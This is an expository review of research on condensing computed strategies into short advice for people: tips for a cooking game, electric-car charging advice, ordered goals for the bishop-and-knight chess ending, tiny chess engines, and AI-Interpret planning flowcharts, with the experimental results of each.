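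A baseline method replaces *Q*\* with a count of how often the optimal player takes each action in each situation, so it favours that player's most frequent moves, whether or not they matter.

The *Q*\* rule can overrate a tip because it assumes perfect play after the recommended action, even when only an expert could manage it. A chess tip chosen this way might recommend a sacrifice that wins only if the player follows it with ten exact moves. The rule also assumes that players adopt the tip, but many players in the kitchen game did not.

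In practice the computer had to approximate the values, using a small neural network trained to play the game and a second model fitted to that network's results. The recordings came from the slowest quarter of players, although the same tips ranked highest when Bastani and colleagues used everyone's games. They discarded candidates that applied in fewer than 10% of situations or contradicted the trained network more than half the time. Rules about particular burgers proved too complicated for players, so the researchers merged them into statements of how often a worker should do a job. This produced "Chef should never plate" for the full kitchen and "Server should cook twice" for the kitchen without the chef. Merging the rules removed information about timing. In the optimal strategy the server chops one burger and then cooks two in a row, but readers of the tip have to work out when to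 cook.

### What the tips achieved

In the easier version, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the harder one, 1,011 people played two rounds with the chef and then four without. Each player saw the computed tip, the baseline method's tip, a tip chosen by earlier players, or no tip. In the harder version, these conditions applied only after the chef left; before that, everyone, including the control group, saw "Chef should never plate".

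The averages for the final round come from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*:

| Source of tip | Tip with the chef | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Computed from *Q*\* | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Baseline method | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
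| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |

The computed tip closed 18% of the gap in the harder version. In the easier version it closed 23%, or 35% using the article's own average of 22.5 steps for this group. The article describes the earlier players' tips as better than no tip in both versions, but in the appendix, players who read them did slightly worse than the control group in the easier version. The computer had predicted gains of 2.43 and 2.32 steps from the two computed tips, but by the appendix's figures, players gained only about a third of that.

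The computed tip had a larger effect on the share of players who reached the optimum. In the easier version, 35% of players with the computed tip played the final round perfectly, compared with 24 to 29% in the other groups. In the harder version, 19% did, compared with less than 1% in the other groups.

These 19% account for nearly all of the average gain in the harder version. If 19% of the group finished in 34 steps and the whole group averaged 37.14, the other players averaged about 37.9, about the same as players without a tip. "Server should cook twice" therefore led about one reader in five to perfect play and made little difference to the rest.

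The published results also exclude about a third of the 2,025 people who started the easier version and nearly half of the 1,965 who started the harder one. These people had failed an attention check, not followed the instructions, or been too slow. Bastani and colleagues had registered these criteria in advance and ran all the conditions at the same time. The comparison could still be biased if the tips affected who was excluded, and removing slow players is awkward because the tip was chosen to help them.

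### A true tip that hurt and a wrong one that didn't

The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of the optimal strategy, but players who read it needed half a step more than players without advice, which amounts to closing −14% of the gap. Plating comes at the end of the game, while the delay arises earlier, at the cooking stage. If a player still has the sous-chef cook three burgers, adding two plating jobs gives more work to a worker who is already overloaded. The same tip works well once the server cooks twice, because the sous-chef then has time to plate.

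Bastani and colleagues attribute the baseline tip's failure to the unfamiliar situations that a tip creates. This is in tension with their rule for choosing tips, which assumes that a tip barely changes the situations players face. They report no substantial shift in practice, but the baseline tip's failure shows that the assumption overlooks how unfamiliar situations can hurt players' performance.

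The players' own tip, "Server should cook once", contradicts the optimal strategy, in which the server cooks a second burger. Bastani and colleagues asked 172 people who had just finished the harder version to pick the most useful tip from a list that included the computed one. "Server should cook once" received 28% of the votes and "Server should never cook" 24%. These players had spent two rounds learning that the server is a terrible cook, and after the chef left they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Very few players find the optimal strategy without help, so hardly any of the voters can have seen the benefit of the second burger.

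The top 5%, 10% and 25% of players all preferred the same tip as everyone else, so asking only the best players would not have helped. Similarly, the best players of Levari and colleagues' word game gave no better advice than the rest. In the easier version of the kitchen game, the winning tip was "Strategically leave some workers idle", which is correct but doesn't say which workers or when.

Players who read the wrong tip finished slightly ahead of the control group. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, point out that a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once. If that solution is easier to find than the 34-step one, the wrong tip may be the better advice for someone who plays only a round or two.

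### Why many players ignored the good tip

Compliance with "Server should cook twice" rose from 24% to 48% over the four rounds, while 83 to 88% of players followed the wrong tip, "Server should cook once". Players in the control group had the server cook once about as often without reading the tip, so most players who followed it would have done the same anyway.

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had received the computed tip and compared them with the players' results. Some players treated the tip as a rule, others as a hint or something to try once, and many ignored it at first because the server is slow. One player ignored it for two rounds, finishing each in 38 steps, then followed it by letting the server cook twice and finished the next two rounds in 34 steps each. Another made the same switch after two rounds of 36 steps but then needed 38 and 39. A third tried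 the tip in the first round, needed 41 steps and never used it again.

In a new study with 60 players, 65% agreed that the tip felt counter-intuitive. Players who found it counter-intuitive, hard to carry out or harmful when they tried it were less likely to plan to use it in later rounds. Among those who at first saw the tip as flawed and did not intend to follow it, 47% still agreed that it had drawn their attention to ideas they would otherwise have missed.

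To test whether compliance was the obstacle, Bastani and colleagues ran a follow-up with 1,496 players, all of whom saw the computed tip at some point. One group received the maximum bonus in each of the first two rounds without the chef if the server cooked twice. Another also read a message saying that most of the best players had adopted the rule and reached 34 steps. A third group got both the bonus offer and the message, and a fourth saw "Server should cook once" before the computed tip.

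In the final round, after the payments had ended, compliance was 18 percentage points higher in the paid group than among players who had seen only the tip. It was 13 points higher with both measures and 8 points higher with the message alone. The gradual introduction made no meaningful difference. The paid group finished 0.4 steps faster, and the group with both measures only 0.01 steps faster. The message alone seems to have made players 0.2 steps slower, but that difference is well within chance.

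Bastani and colleagues conclude that getting people to follow a tip isn't enough, because they may not know how to fit it into the rest of their play. The paid group's results are less discouraging than that conclusion suggests. In the main experiment, final-round compliance of about 48% came with a gain of 0.68 steps. At that rate, another 18 points of compliance should be worth about a quarter of a step, and the paid players gained more than that. The group with both measures supports the conclusion better, since its compliance rose by 13 points and its performance hardly changed.

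Distrust of computers doesn't seem to have been the problem, since players in the main experiment didn't know where their tip came from. In a small pilot with 90 players, those who learned that an AI algorithm had chosen the tip followed it about as often as those who didn't.

### Learning more than the tip says

A player who has read "Server should cook twice" still has to work out most of the schedule. Bastani and colleagues describe the optimal strategy without the chef in eight parts, which cover how many burgers each worker chops, cooks and plates, in what order, and when to hold back a cooked burger. They measured how often each group followed tips it had not seen, to check whether players discovered the other parts.

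Readers of the computed tip often had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, both of which are part of the optimal strategy. Readers of the other tips did not learn the parts of the strategy that their tips left out. "Server should cook once" became less common only among readers of the computed tip.

Some of this follows directly from obeying the tip. A server who cooks two burgers is busy for 24 steps and has little time to chop, so other workers must do most of the chopping. That server also can't follow the wrong strategy of cooking exactly once, so the decline of that strategy only shows that people followed the tip. The 19% who finished in 34 steps are stronger evidence of further insight, because they must also have got the order of the jobs right, which isn't in the tip and which almost nobody found without it.

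Players needed several rounds for this. In their second round without the chef, those who had read the computed tip averaged 37.77 steps, slightly better than the control group's average in its fourth round. They learned from the tip which part of the game was worth experimenting with and worked out the rest by experimenting, which a reader with only one attempt could not do.

### The information in four words

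The earlier players chose from a list of 13 or 14 tips. Picking one of 14 equally likely tips takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. The sentence "Server should cook twice" has 24 characters, or roughly 24 bits at one bit per character of ordinary English. Somebody who already knows the list doesn't need most of those bits.

But readers would not have considered the candidates equally likely. About 85% of players would have let the server cook once without being told, so that tip carries only about 0.2 bits in a code fitted to their expectations. The computed tip surprised its readers, so it carried more. Without it, fewer than 1% of players reached optimal play, which corresponds to more than 6.6 bits of missing information. With it, 19% did, which leaves 2.4 bits. By this estimate, the tip supplied at least 4.2 bits towards the optimal strategy, and players had to find the rest by experimenting.

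People were also reluctant to follow the tip because it surprised them. A teacher who avoids counter-intuitive advice will get better compliance, but will mostly tell people to do things they already do. One response is to account for the expected reluctance when choosing the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) study recommendations for people who follow them only part of the time in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Bastani and colleagues thought compliance was too hard to predict before anyone had seen the tip.

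### From one kitchen to other tasks

The kitchen has no chance events and no opponent, and every round without the chef starts from the same position with the same four burgers. "Server should cook twice" solves a bottleneck in that one problem. With six burgers or a faster server, the best tip might be different, and Bastani and colleagues did not test whether readers could adapt. The tip helps over several rounds, but a chess player needs advice that still works in positions nobody has seen before.

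Bastani and colleagues chose a game without chance so that players could learn from a few attempts. They believe the results extend to tasks with random events, although people would need more experience to work out the parts of a strategy that a tip leaves out. They expect computed tips to have less of an advantage when the best strategy is intuitive, since experienced people can recommend it themselves. The advantage might also shrink when the best strategy is so complicated that readers can't work out the rest from a tip. Longer advice would not easily fix this, since players in pilot studies failed to follow combinations of tips, even when all the tips belonged to an optimal strategy.

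A later pair of experiments does include random events. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had people drive a virtual electric car along a motorway with unpredictable traffic and decide at each exit whether to stop and how much to charge. Precise advice gave a number, such as "Exit at this stop and charge 60%". Broad advice gave the reasoning behind the number, such as "Charge enough to cover this segment and the next". Both came from the same computed strategy. Specifying a charge level between 0 and 100% takes up to 6.7 bits, while choosing between driving on, charging for one segment and charging for two takes only 1.6. Drivers given broad advice have to calculate the exact charge from the map.

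Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible journey to 1 for the best. In the first study, with 90 participants, in the last round with advice under the harder traffic pattern, readers of precise advice scored 0.95 and readers of broad advice scored 0.65. In the second study, with 400 participants, the scores were 0.98 and 0.92. Adding "assuming worst-case traffic" to the broad advice made no difference, which suggests that readers lost points when converting words into numbers.

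The ranking of the groups changed once the advice was removed. In the second study, participants who had received no explanations later drove the familiar route with different traffic ranges. Among them, those who had read broad advice scored 0.87 and those who had read precise advice scored 0.72. On a longer, unfamiliar route, all groups scored 0.86. In the first study, the broad-advice group scored slightly higher on a longer route, but the difference could be due to chance. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri argue that broad advice helps most when the new task differs moderately from the old one. They don't offer a way to measure that difference in advance, so their argument is hard to apply to a new case.

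A sentence of explanation removed most of the disadvantage of precise advice. Some participants also read why the recommendation made sense, for example that fewer stops save time because each exit takes 30 minutes. On the familiar route, the explanations raised the later scores of participants given precise advice from 0.75 to 0.87. Participants given broad advice scored slightly lower with explanations, 0.85 instead of 0.89.

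## Ordered goals for chess endgames

Chess endings are a harder test of reusable advice than the kitchen game, because the same few pieces can be arranged in many ways. The ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king has up to 1.75 million positions with the stronger side to move, not counting mirror images, and a tablebase gives the best move in every one. In 2009 the Ljubljana computer scientists Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko condensed this table into ten goals and a default, which they described in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*.

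### Why the ending is hard to remember

White, the stronger side, can force mate only in or next to a corner of the bishop's colour, so the black king heads for one of the other two corners. White has to drive it out and along the edge to a corner of the right colour, without losing a piece or leaving Black with no legal move, which would be a draw. White also has to mate within 50 moves, or Black can claim a draw. Perfect play takes up to 33 moves. Guid, Možina and colleagues note in *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames* that even grandmasters have failed to win this endgame.

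Wästlund (2025) suggests in *The bishop and knight checkmate on a large chessboard* that players find the mate tricky because they can't see how it would work in general. On an ordinary board, White can drive the black king from corner to corner only because the opposite edge is close enough to stop it from escaping. On a much larger board the king would get away, so the method looks like a lucky accident. Alex Bell even wrote in 1972 that the mate was impossible on larger boards (quoted in *Huberman*, Chessprogramming wiki).

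White can force checkmate with a bishop and knight on large boards. White's king and bishop guard a diagonal that the black king cannot cross. If the black king runs along this barrier, White's king follows, and if it lingers, the knight comes to help. Eventually the bishop can move to a shorter diagonal, and White repeats the process in a smaller triangle. Julius Telesin outlined this method in 1983, and Wästlund filled in the details. The method is slow because the number of moves grows with the board's area. Telesin's limit for a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares was 1,028,000 moves.

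A tablebase contains neither plan in readable form. It gives a move and the number of moves to mate, and it ranks a mate in 20 above a mate in 21 even if the slower one follows a much simpler plan. A student who looks up positions gets worked examples without explanations, and has to guess which features of each position mattered. Guid and colleagues therefore look for a theory between the rules of chess and the solutions in the table, simple enough to memorise and complete enough to lead to mate.

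### From the table to ten goals

Writing chess advice as an ordered list of goals goes back to Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh who published a theory of advice in 1977. With Bratko, he developed a notation called Advice Language 1. A programmer lists goals in order of preference, and the program searches a few moves ahead for a way to force the first one against every reply. If it finds none, it tries the next. In Bratko's advice for king and rook against king, for example, White shrinks the area open to the black king if possible, and otherwise brings the white king closer.

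A list of ordered goals can stay short because the search works out the moves, but it can still contain mistakes. The Edinburgh thesis *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* set out to prove such lists correct and found errors in one of Bratko's.

Experts also find it hard to write general rules. Michie and Hayes-Michie argue in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988) that experts overestimate how well they know the rules behind their own skill and teach apprentices mainly through carefully ordered examples. The Ljubljana group therefore asked its chess expert only about single positions, using a method called argument-based machine learning.

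The program picks a position that its current rules don't handle and prompts the expert for the goal White should pursue there and the reasons for it. It turns these reasons into a new rule and applies the rule to other positions. It then uses the tablebase to find counter-examples, in which White can reach the goal but gets no closer to mate. The program shows one to the expert, who explains the difference, and uses the explanation to revise the rule.

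Suppose the expert says that White should drive the black king to the edge because it is still near the centre. The program may find a position where this sends the king to a wrong-coloured corner. The expert can then add a condition, or a more urgent goal that blocks the king's way to that corner. The expert never has to state the whole strategy at once, and checking the advice against the table reveals errors that the expert might miss.

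Each finished rule combines some conditions with one goal that White can reach within a fixed number of plies. A simplified rule of this kind would be:

If the black king is not on the edge of the board, White's goal is to force it closer to the edge within 6 plies without losing a piece.

In the version for students, this becomes "drive the black king to the edge". According to Wästlund, that is step 1 of the published instructions, and step 2 is to force the king to the appropriate corner. Step 1 omits the search depth and the safety of the pieces, which a chess player is expected to supply.

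The order of the goals also carries information. Checkmate comes first, so White never passes up a mate to improve the position. White pursues the more modest goals further down only when the better ones are out of reach. The default applies when White can reach none of the ten.

If the default and each goal are written as 15-word sentences, the list has 165 words and carries about 900 bits. A full table with five bits for each move would take nearly nine million bits, roughly 10,000 times as many. The list can replace the table only for a reader who can find the moves that achieve each goal.

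### What the tests measured

The Ljubljana group tested the goals with a program that searched 6 plies ahead. It mated from all 100 hard starting positions. There are usually several ways to reach a goal, and the program averaged 32 moves when it always chose the quickest and 38 when it always chose the slowest. According to Guid and colleagues, even the slowest execution stays within the 50-move limit. This matters because human readers will rarely find the quickest way.

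Chess engines of the time, also limited to 6 plies, mated from none of the 100 positions, while the search guided by the goals mated from all of them. A 6-ply search is therefore not enough without good guidance. The comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the goals, though, because each engine had its own way of evaluating positions.

Six plies is also a lot of calculation for a person. If White has 20 moves in a typical position and Black has five, there are a million possible sequences of three moves by each side. Checking a plan White has already chosen is much easier, because only Black's replies vary, which leaves 125 sequences. Many of these will be similar, and a good player can skip most of them. A beginner may know the right goal and still fail to find the plan.

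The 2009 paper did not measure whether anyone learned the ending from the instructions. Three chess teachers read and approved the instructions. This is weak evidence because readers can misjudge advice, as they did in Levari and colleagues' word game.

The same researchers later built an online tutor on these rules. It uses a general version of the method, which Možina, Guid and colleagues (2012) present in *Goal-Oriented Conceptualization of Procedural Knowledge*. The tutor shows the student a position and a goal, and a search engine checks whether each move leads to the goal. A skill meter estimates how well the student has mastered each rule. The search engine also works out which goals are achievable, which readers of the plain text have to do themselves. Success with the tutor would therefore not show that the text alone is enough.

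In a separate play mode, the student plays the ending against the computer with only basic hints and can't take back a move. Comparing results from this mode with and without the instructions would show how much the text helps, but Guid and colleagues had not yet evaluated the tutor with students when they described it in 2013. De Bruin (2006) studied whether explaining and predicting moves helps novices understand chess principles, and how well novices monitor their own progress with an endgame. That work is older than the ten goals, so it doesn't show how well people learn from them.

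### What chess books leave to the reader

An earlier project gives some idea of how much readers have to add to endgame advice. In *A Program to Play Chess End Games* (1968), Barbara Huberman (later Barbara Liskov) tried to turn the instructions in standard chess books into a program for three endings, including bishop and knight. She expected to add only a little information, because the books were written for beginners.

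Her program uses two tests, called *better* and *worse*, to compare a later position with the current one. It searches for a way to force a better position against every reply, while avoiding worse ones. One principle in the world champion José Raúl Capablanca's book is to drive the enemy king to the edge. If *f*(*x*) means that the king is confined to the edge in position *x*, a later position *q* is better than the current position *p* when

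*f*(*q*) is true and *f*(*p*) is false.

Huberman found that the principles in the chess books account for only some of the moves, and that most come more directly from the worked examples. Readers have to decide which features of an example matter. The books gave so little guidance on the first half of the bishop-and-knight ending that Huberman had to devise her own method. She measured progress by the size of the triangle behind the bishop's diagonal, much as Telesin's later method does.

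The finished program could mate from any starting position in which White can win, and Huberman gave an informal proof of this. But she called the translation "surprisingly difficult" because the books require students to infer much more than she had expected. People who learn from such a book gain part of their skill from their own inferences, so they need to know more than the length of the text suggests.

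Van den Herik (1983), in *Representation of Experts' Knowledge in a Subdomain of Chess Intelligence*, instead sorted positions in the bishop-and-knight ending into 28 classes by similarity. A player who uses such a scheme has to recognise a position's class before choosing a move. The boundaries between classes have to be precise, because a player who misclassifies a position may choose the wrong move.

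Huberman found it easy to decide roughly what the stages of an ending were but difficult to define them exactly. Ordered goals need less precision because the search can test whether a goal is within reach. A reader who can't search loses this advantage and may find a class of positions with a fixed instruction easier to use. Nobody seems to have given both kinds of advice to the same players.

### Two bishops against a knight

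No one has managed to summarize the similar-looking ending of king and two bishops against king and knight in this way. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who built many of the early tablebases, computed the ending completely and found wins that take as many as 66 moves. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it for a year. When Michie's group tested him, he still failed to win many of the winning positions. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had at least partly mastered the ending but could not master all of it.

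A knight gives Black more ways to fight back. A lone king has at most eight moves and can only capture a piece next to it. A king and knight have up to 16 moves between them, and the knight can attack both bishops at once. If Black exchanges the knight for a bishop, the game is drawn, because White can't force mate with the other bishop. A plan that works against most replies may therefore fail against one, and listing the exceptions makes any description of the plan longer.

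The two endings also differ in how easily a player can see progress. Huberman's method needs signs of progress that occur often enough for the program to search from one to the next. With bishop and knight, the signs are that the black king gets closer to the edge and then to the correct corner, or that the triangle around it shrinks. Even these signs are imperfect, because Huberman found a few positions in which the only good move seemed to enlarge the triangle, so she could not forbid such moves.

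In the two-bishops ending, a player may have to make many accurate moves before anything recognisable happens. The tablebase shows that each of these moves brings the win closer, but no familiar concept explains why. The Ljubljana expert could draw on methods for the bishop-and-knight mate that chess players had known for generations, but Roycroft had to work out many of the necessary concepts himself.

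Michie and Hayes-Michie next tried an ending they expected to be even harder, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases, the first step towards a list of goals. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had intimidated the grandmasters, though some may have been too busy.

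The two-bishops ending may still have a short description. The program that followed the ten goals never overlooked anything within 6 plies, while Roycroft had to calculate in his head. Some of his failures may have been calculation errors, and a program with the same understanding might have won more often. How short the advice for an ending can be depends on how much search its reader can do.

### How search replaces text

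For the bishop-and-knight ending, one can compare the advice that readers with different amounts of search would need.

| Reader's search | Sufficient advice |
|---|---|
| 1 ply | The distance to mate for every position |
| 6 plies | Ten ordered goals and a default |
| 65 plies, enough for the longest mate | "Checkmate" |

Huberman saw this trade-off in her own program. If it had counted only checkmate as progress, it would always have chosen the best move, but the search would have been far too large. Extra rules shortened the search but made some wins slower. She also tried having the program write part of the advice. In the rook ending, it recorded the features shared by the successful lines of its search. It worked through a series of positions that had at first required a search, and by the end it could move immediately in seven out of ten.

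The Ljubljana group fixes the search depth before the expert starts to explain positions. Guid and colleagues point out that this makes it possible to adapt the rules to the students' level. For beginners who can see only two plies ahead, the expert would have to supply smaller goals, and probably more of them, while a strong player could manage with a few distant ones.

The most striking examples of short text combined with deep search are complete chess programs of at most 4,096 bytes. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running competition between chess programs, holds an event for them. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* puts the two best, ice4 and 4ku, above 3000 Elo, higher than any human has ever reached. In the event's fourth edition, ice4 scored 43.5 out of 48 without losing a game and reached a rating of 3041, while 4ku came second with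 40 points (Chessdom, *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine*). By May 2025, such programs had passed 3100 (Chessdom, *Surprising leader at TCEC Swiss 8 after four rounds*, 2025).

These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't translate directly into human ratings, and they vary from list to list. *4ku 3.0* (Masaitis) gives version 2.0 of 4ku a rating of 2692 on CCRL, a widely used computer rating list. Chessengeria reports 2789 for the same version on another list, after 506 games. Either figure would be well above the 2500 a human needs for the grandmaster title.

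Four kilobytes is 32,768 bits, as much information as about 6,000 words of ordinary English. *chess engine for android 4ku 20* (2023) explains how 4ku's small version uses this space. The developers remove everything unnecessary from the source code and compress it, and the computer unpacks it and translates it into a working program at launch. The computer therefore needs to have the software for this already, just as a human reader needs to know English. The code has to include the rules of chess and a search method, which leaves less room for advice on what makes a position good.

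Better use of the same space also makes a program much stronger. Versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 of 4ku all had to fit into 4,096 bytes. In a 3,000-game match that Masaitis reports in *4ku 2.0*, version 2.0 scored 71% against version 1.1, a lead of about 159 Elo points. Version 3.0 gained another 167 points in games against version 2.0.

Rough advice can be enough for such a program because the search corrects many of its errors. For example, a beginner who follows the rule "prefer positions in which you have more pieces" without looking ahead will capture an unprotected pawn and may lose the queen two moves later. A program that applies the same rule at the end of a search will calculate that the capture loses the queen and leave the pawn alone. The rule only has to compare positions many moves ahead, after most of the immediate captures and threats have played out.

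In three minutes of thought on a move, a person who examines one position per second covers 180 positions, while a computer that examines a million per second covers 180 million. With 35 legal moves per position and the best possible pruning (skipping lines that cannot change the decision), each additional ply multiplies the work by about six, so the person can search about three plies ahead and the computer between ten and eleven. Real engines look further by also skipping lines that are unlikely to matter, and human players look further along a few lines chosen by experience.

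More text still helps a program that can search this deeply. According to Chessengeria, Stockfish 15.1 is 613 times the size of 4ku 2.0, apparently counting 4ku's standard version, which takes up tens of kilobytes. In 2025 Chessdom rated Stockfish above 3700, about 600 points ahead of the four-kilobyte programs. By the Elo formula, a 600-point lead gives an expected score of .97. Much of Stockfish's extra space holds a neural network that evaluates positions, and a person could not use its millions of numbers as advice at the board.

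## Flowcharts and logic rules derived from computed strategies

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) presents AI-Interpret, a method that turns a computed strategy into a short logical formula. A person can then draw the formula as a flowchart, which covers every decision in the task, unlike a tip in the kitchen game.

### From a computed strategy to two questions

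In the test game, a monkey climbs a tree from the ground to the top. The trunk splits into three branches, and each branch has two nodes in a row before it forks into two final nodes. This makes 12 nodes and six possible paths of three nodes each. Every node hides a gain or a loss. Before climbing, the player can look at as many nodes as they like for $1 each. The score is the total value of the nodes on the chosen path minus the fees.

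The hard part is deciding which node to look at next and when to stop. In one version of the game, nodes are worth 2 or 4 points on the lowest level, 4 or 8 on the middle level, and 24 or 48 at the top. Each value is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The player can face more than 16 million combinations of seen and unseen values, with up to 13 options in each (12 nodes, or stop). A table listing the choice for every combination would take about 62 million bits.

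AI-Interpret needs examples of good play. For large problems, reinforcement learning can supply them, by finding a strategy through trial and error. This tree is small enough for an exact calculation. The method then works as follows:

1. The optimal strategy plays 64 rounds, and the program records every decision.
2. The program describes each decision by its yes-or-no answers to 14,206 questions, such as "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" and "Was the previously observed value a 48?"
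3. It groups decisions with similar answers into clusters, 18 of them in this version, and ignores the tiny ones. Each cluster receives a value, which is the probability of the best formula for that cluster multiplied by the cluster's share of all decisions. Large clusters that are easy to describe thus get high values.
4. It searches for a formula that fits all the clusters. The formula may list several alternative sets of conditions, with at most five conditions in each set.
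5. It plays 100,000 rounds with the formula. If the average score is at least 70% of the optimum, it accepts the formula. Otherwise it drops the cluster with the lowest value and searches again.

When several formulas perform about equally well, the program chooses the one with the fewest conditions. In this version, the resulting strategy is to look at the top nodes until a 48 appears, then climb. Picking two questions from a list of 14,206 takes about 28 bits.

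One can calculate by hand how well this rule does. The chance that at least one of the six top nodes holds a gain of 48 is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or 82%. A player who stops at the first 48, or after seeing all six, looks at 3.3 nodes on average and scores about 39.7 points, compared with 39.97 for the optimal strategy. The flowchart itself scored 39.17 in simulation, probably because a player who takes it literally and finds no 48 goes on to lose points by inspecting the lower levels too.

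However, the 28-bit figure excludes a lot of human work. Skirzyński and colleagues designed the vocabulary of questions for this game, translated the chosen ones into English by hand and refined the wording in pilot studies. A short formula is possible only if somebody has already supplied the right concepts, just as the rule "bet from 700 up" requires a learner who knows about cut-offs.

### What players gained from the flowcharts

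Skirzyński and colleagues tested three versions of the game, each with a different group of online participants. In the second version, the large values are at the bottom of the tree, and in the third, nodes at every level are worth 5 or 10 points. Half of the participants saw a flowchart while they played ten rounds, and the others used their own strategies. The scores below are averages per round, based on the values each player had uncovered before climbing.

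| Large values | Players | Own strategy | With flowchart | Flowchart followed exactly | Optimal strategy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top | 157 | 28.41 | 34.47 | 39.17 | 39.97 | 52% |
| At the bottom | 146 | 22.75 | 24.02 | 28.47 | 30.14 | 17% |
| Same on all levels | 119 | 4.17 | 5.95 | 7.03 | 9.33 | 34% |

Skirzyński and colleagues prefer medians because the scores are skewed, and these give 53%, 22% and 41%. The gain in the bottom-heavy version could be due to chance. The right approach in that version is to look at the nearest nodes first, which people tend to do anyway, so they had little to learn from the flowchart.

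The table also shows that in the top-heavy version, shortening the optimal strategy to a flowchart lost only 0.8 points, while readers lost another 4.7 by not following the flowchart exactly. When all levels had the same values, the simplification lost 2.3 points and the readers' deviations lost 1.1. A longer flowchart might therefore help when all levels have the same values, but it would not help in the top-heavy version, where readers already failed to carry out two simple instructions.

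The readers in the last version had much more preparation. Their sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, they practised the flowchart's terms beforehand, and the computer took them through the questions one at a time during play. In all three experiments, the researchers paid flowchart readers for following the flowchart and the other players for their scores. The experiments therefore tested whether people can use a flowchart more than whether they would choose to.

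A fourth experiment, with 440 players, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether their first step was on the best path. If it wasn't, they saw the right direction and had to wait at least a few seconds, with longer waits for bigger mistakes. Across all three versions, the median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. The flowchart was clearly better in the top-heavy version and in the one where all levels had the same values, but made no difference in the bottom-heavy one. Its overall advantage lasted through all ten rounds.

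This was weak feedback, because it was about which path the player chose, while the strategy is about where to look. A player who looked in the right places could still receive a penalty through bad luck. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) describes another tutor that responded to every look. People who had practised with it planned better afterwards in a different version of the game. The flowchart experiments didn't test readers afterwards without the flowchart, so they can't show whether those readers learned anything lasting.

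### Dropping what no simple rule covers

Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with two simpler methods to find out what the clustering contributes. One was Logical Program Policies, the older method that AI-Interpret builds on, which tries to fit all the demonstrations at once. The other drops demonstrations at random until it finds a formula. The researchers tested the methods on the three versions of the game and a fourth, each with demonstrations from 8, 64 or 128 rounds. This made 12 problems, and they ran every method ten times on each.

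AI-Interpret found an acceptable formula in all 120 runs, the random method in 40, and the older method in 26. On average, their formulas scored 87%, 31%, and 20% of the optimum, respectively, but these averages count every failure as zero. When the other two methods did produce a formula, it scored roughly 90% of the optimum, although most of these runs were in the easy top-heavy version. Clustering therefore helps mainly by making the program more likely to find a usable rule.

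The older method did worse with more demonstrations. In the top-heavy version, its average fell from 69% of the optimum with 8 rounds to 39% with 128. A larger sample is more likely to contain unusual decisions that the vocabulary can't describe, and a single such decision can rule out every short formula.

AI-Interpret based its formulas on only 59% of the demonstrated decisions on average. It could discard the rest because they made little difference to the score, which it checks over the whole game. Discarding decisions would be riskier in a game where an opponent could seek out the exceptions. The monkey has no opponent, so these experiments don't measure exploitability.

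The same approach can describe the strategies people already use. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) applied a related program to recordings of people playing the monkey game. Other researchers had catalogued 79 strategies by hand from such recordings. The program found only four, but these covered about half of the relevant cases, and readers understood its descriptions about as well as those written by people. A teacher could use such descriptions to see which part of a good strategy students are missing.

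### From flowcharts to step-by-step instructions

A flowchart from AI-Interpret is awkward to use because it only tests whether a particular click is right. The reader has to pick a node, go through the questions, and start again with another node if the answer is no. Becker and colleagues therefore developed a program that converts the formula behind the flowchart into instructions in the order the reader needs them.

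The program splits the formula into its alternative sets of conditions and uses the demonstrations to find the order in which the sets apply and what changes between one and the next. It turns these changes into "until" clauses. The program then deletes any condition whose removal makes the demonstrations more probable, and translates the result into English with a dictionary written for the task. For the top-heavy game, the resulting instruction is to look at the unseen nodes on the highest level until the last value seen is the maximum or all the nodes on that level are open. The second stopping condition keeps the reader from paying to see the lower levels.

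Before building this program, Becker and colleagues tested whether instructions are easier to follow than a flowchart. They took the strategy for the version with the same values on all levels and marked the relevant properties of each node with colours. One group of 21 people used the flowchart. Another 21 read two handwritten sentences, the first of which was "Click the nodes that contain green and orange until you find a +10."

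With the instructions, 85% of clicks agreed with the strategy, compared with 69% with the flowchart, and a round took 21 seconds instead of 32. The clicks would have earned 6.6 points with the instructions and 5.5 with the flowchart, though this difference could be due to chance. Players without advice in the earlier study averaged 4.2. By these figures, the instructions closed 47% of the gap and the flowchart 25%, even though both describe the same strategy. The comparison with the earlier players is rough, because the colours helped the readers and the new participants didn't know they were playing for points.

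A second experiment, with 109 people, used instructions that the program had written, and participants were free to ignore them. One task was to plan a road trip that ends in a city with an airport. Looking up a hotel price costs $10. Prices along the way differ by at most $15, but one airport city has a room for $20 while the others charge between $260 and $380. Participants could therefore save money by looking up the airport cities first and stopping once they found the $20 room. The other task was to choose among mortgages whose costs depend mainly on the interest rates in later years. Becker and colleagues report that the instructions significantly improved performance in both tasks.

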